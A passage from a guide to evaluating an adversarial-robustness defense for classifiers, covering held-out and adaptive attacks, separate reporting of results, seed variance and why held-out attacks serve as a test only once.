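6. Run the held-out attacks on the final set. Then let a person or a coding agent who knows how the defense works try to break it, with freedom to change the attack itself.
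7. Report clean accuracy and the result of every attack separately, along with the worst case and the spread across seeds.

In step 5, an attack tuned only on the Bayesian winner could make the other two models look more robust than they are. As before, the engineer should recalibrate every classifier before attacking it, and people should check a sample of a chat model judge's decisions under each new attack.

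Five seeds are enough to confirm only fairly large gains. If the adversarial accuracy of one configuration varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two five-seed averages has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a gain of less than about 4 points could easily be due to chance. More seeds improve the comparison between the two chosen configurations, but not that between the search methods, because each search ran only once and its result may be due to luck. Showing that Bayesian optimization generally beats random search on a task requires repeating both searches several times.

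The held-out attacks work as a test only once. If an engineer adjusts the configuration after seeing the results of step 6, those attacks have become part of the search, and the next final test needs new ones.
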